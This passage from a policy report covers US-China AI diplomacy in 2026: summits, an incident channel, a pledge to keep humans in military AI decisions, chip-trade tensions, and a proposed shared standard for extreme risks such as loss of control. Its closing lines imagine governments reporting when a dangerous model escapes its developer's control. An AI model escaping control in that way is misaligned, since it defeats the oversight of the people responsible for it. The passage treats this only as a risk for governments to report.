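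Direct talks became more frequent in 2026. After a summit between Trump and Xi in May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. But he rejected slowing development, saying on 8 September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted by the Center for American Progress. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American technology companies have spread this idea of a race partly to avoid regulation, and that the idea undermines cooperation.

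Later that month Xi visited Washington, and both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. The two governments described the result differently.

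| Source | What it says they agreed or discussed |
|---|---|
| President Trump | The two countries will establish "joint guardrails" on AI |
| Treasury Secretary Bessent | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, and no major operation may start without one |
| Chinese summary of the talks | Greater cooperation on AI and drug controls, and an action plan for "strategic stability" |
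| Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency | Xi said the countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

Trump gave no details of the guardrails, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it rests mainly on Bessent's account, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua's version is compatible with Bessent's but much vaguer.

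The agreement also addresses a different problem than a safety club would. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their certification plan, and the Shenzhen pledge does not cover how private companies train or release models. The "joint guardrails" might cover this, but Trump also says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

Trump described the guardrails as something for "the two of us", which could weaken a club of allies. A government that had passed a costly law in exchange for chips might ask why China was getting its own terms without joining. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, asks whether the rest of the world will have any say if Washington and Beijing set the pace.

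Trade disputes could end the talks. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November chip rule. China had also suspended its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until late November. The broader trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless extended, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but a new Congress that may want tighter chip controls takes office in January.

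### Could two clubs share a minimum standard?

Two rival clubs could still agree on a few rules. GCSP suggests limiting a shared standard to four extreme risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. The standard would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations that are also much more capable than earlier ones. Developers would test these models before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

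The threshold is the easiest part to agree on. South Korea's law uses 10²⁶ operations, and a Chinese standards framework has a special tier for models near that size. At the rate used earlier, a run of that size would take about 100,000 H100s working for a month, which would be hard to hide. But a standard set at 10²⁶ would not cover a run of 5 × 10²⁵, although the EU applies its strictest duties from 10²⁵. A European developer could escape those duties by training a 5 × 10²⁵ model in China and selling it outside the EU. The shared minimum would narrow the differences between rules but not end arbitrage.

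The US and China agree less on testing than GCSP's list of examples implies. The US order of June 2026 rejects mandatory licensing and created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. One of the Chinese examples is a framework from a Shanghai laboratory, not a law. The two governments would also disagree about manipulation, because China's existing assessments cover what a chatbot says about politics. Biological weapons are probably the best place to start, since almost no government disputes the danger and neither country could protect itself alone.

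A shared minimum wouldn't necessarily need trade penalties. If each country does best by matching the other, as in one version of Conitzer's model, each mainly needs to know what the other is doing. Sinocism's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* would have senior officials meet quarterly, with working groups between meetings, to exchange technical knowledge and report incidents to each other. Its author, who says he drafted it with an AI model, doubts that the politics will allow it. Visiting data centres and measuring electricity use are already possible, but each government would have to admit inspectors it suspected of spying.

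The incident channel announced in September is the easiest place to begin, because reporting an accident reveals less than an inspection does. Cooperation may also fail there first. A serious accident could persuade Beijing to control open-weight releases, but Schaefer expects Beijing would close itself off, as it did over COVID-19, and not share what had happened. American companies would also hesitate to give Beijing details of a dangerous failure. KNBA reports that in September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. The two sides could start by sending a short notice when a dangerous model escapes its developer's control or someone steals its weights, without explaining how the model works.
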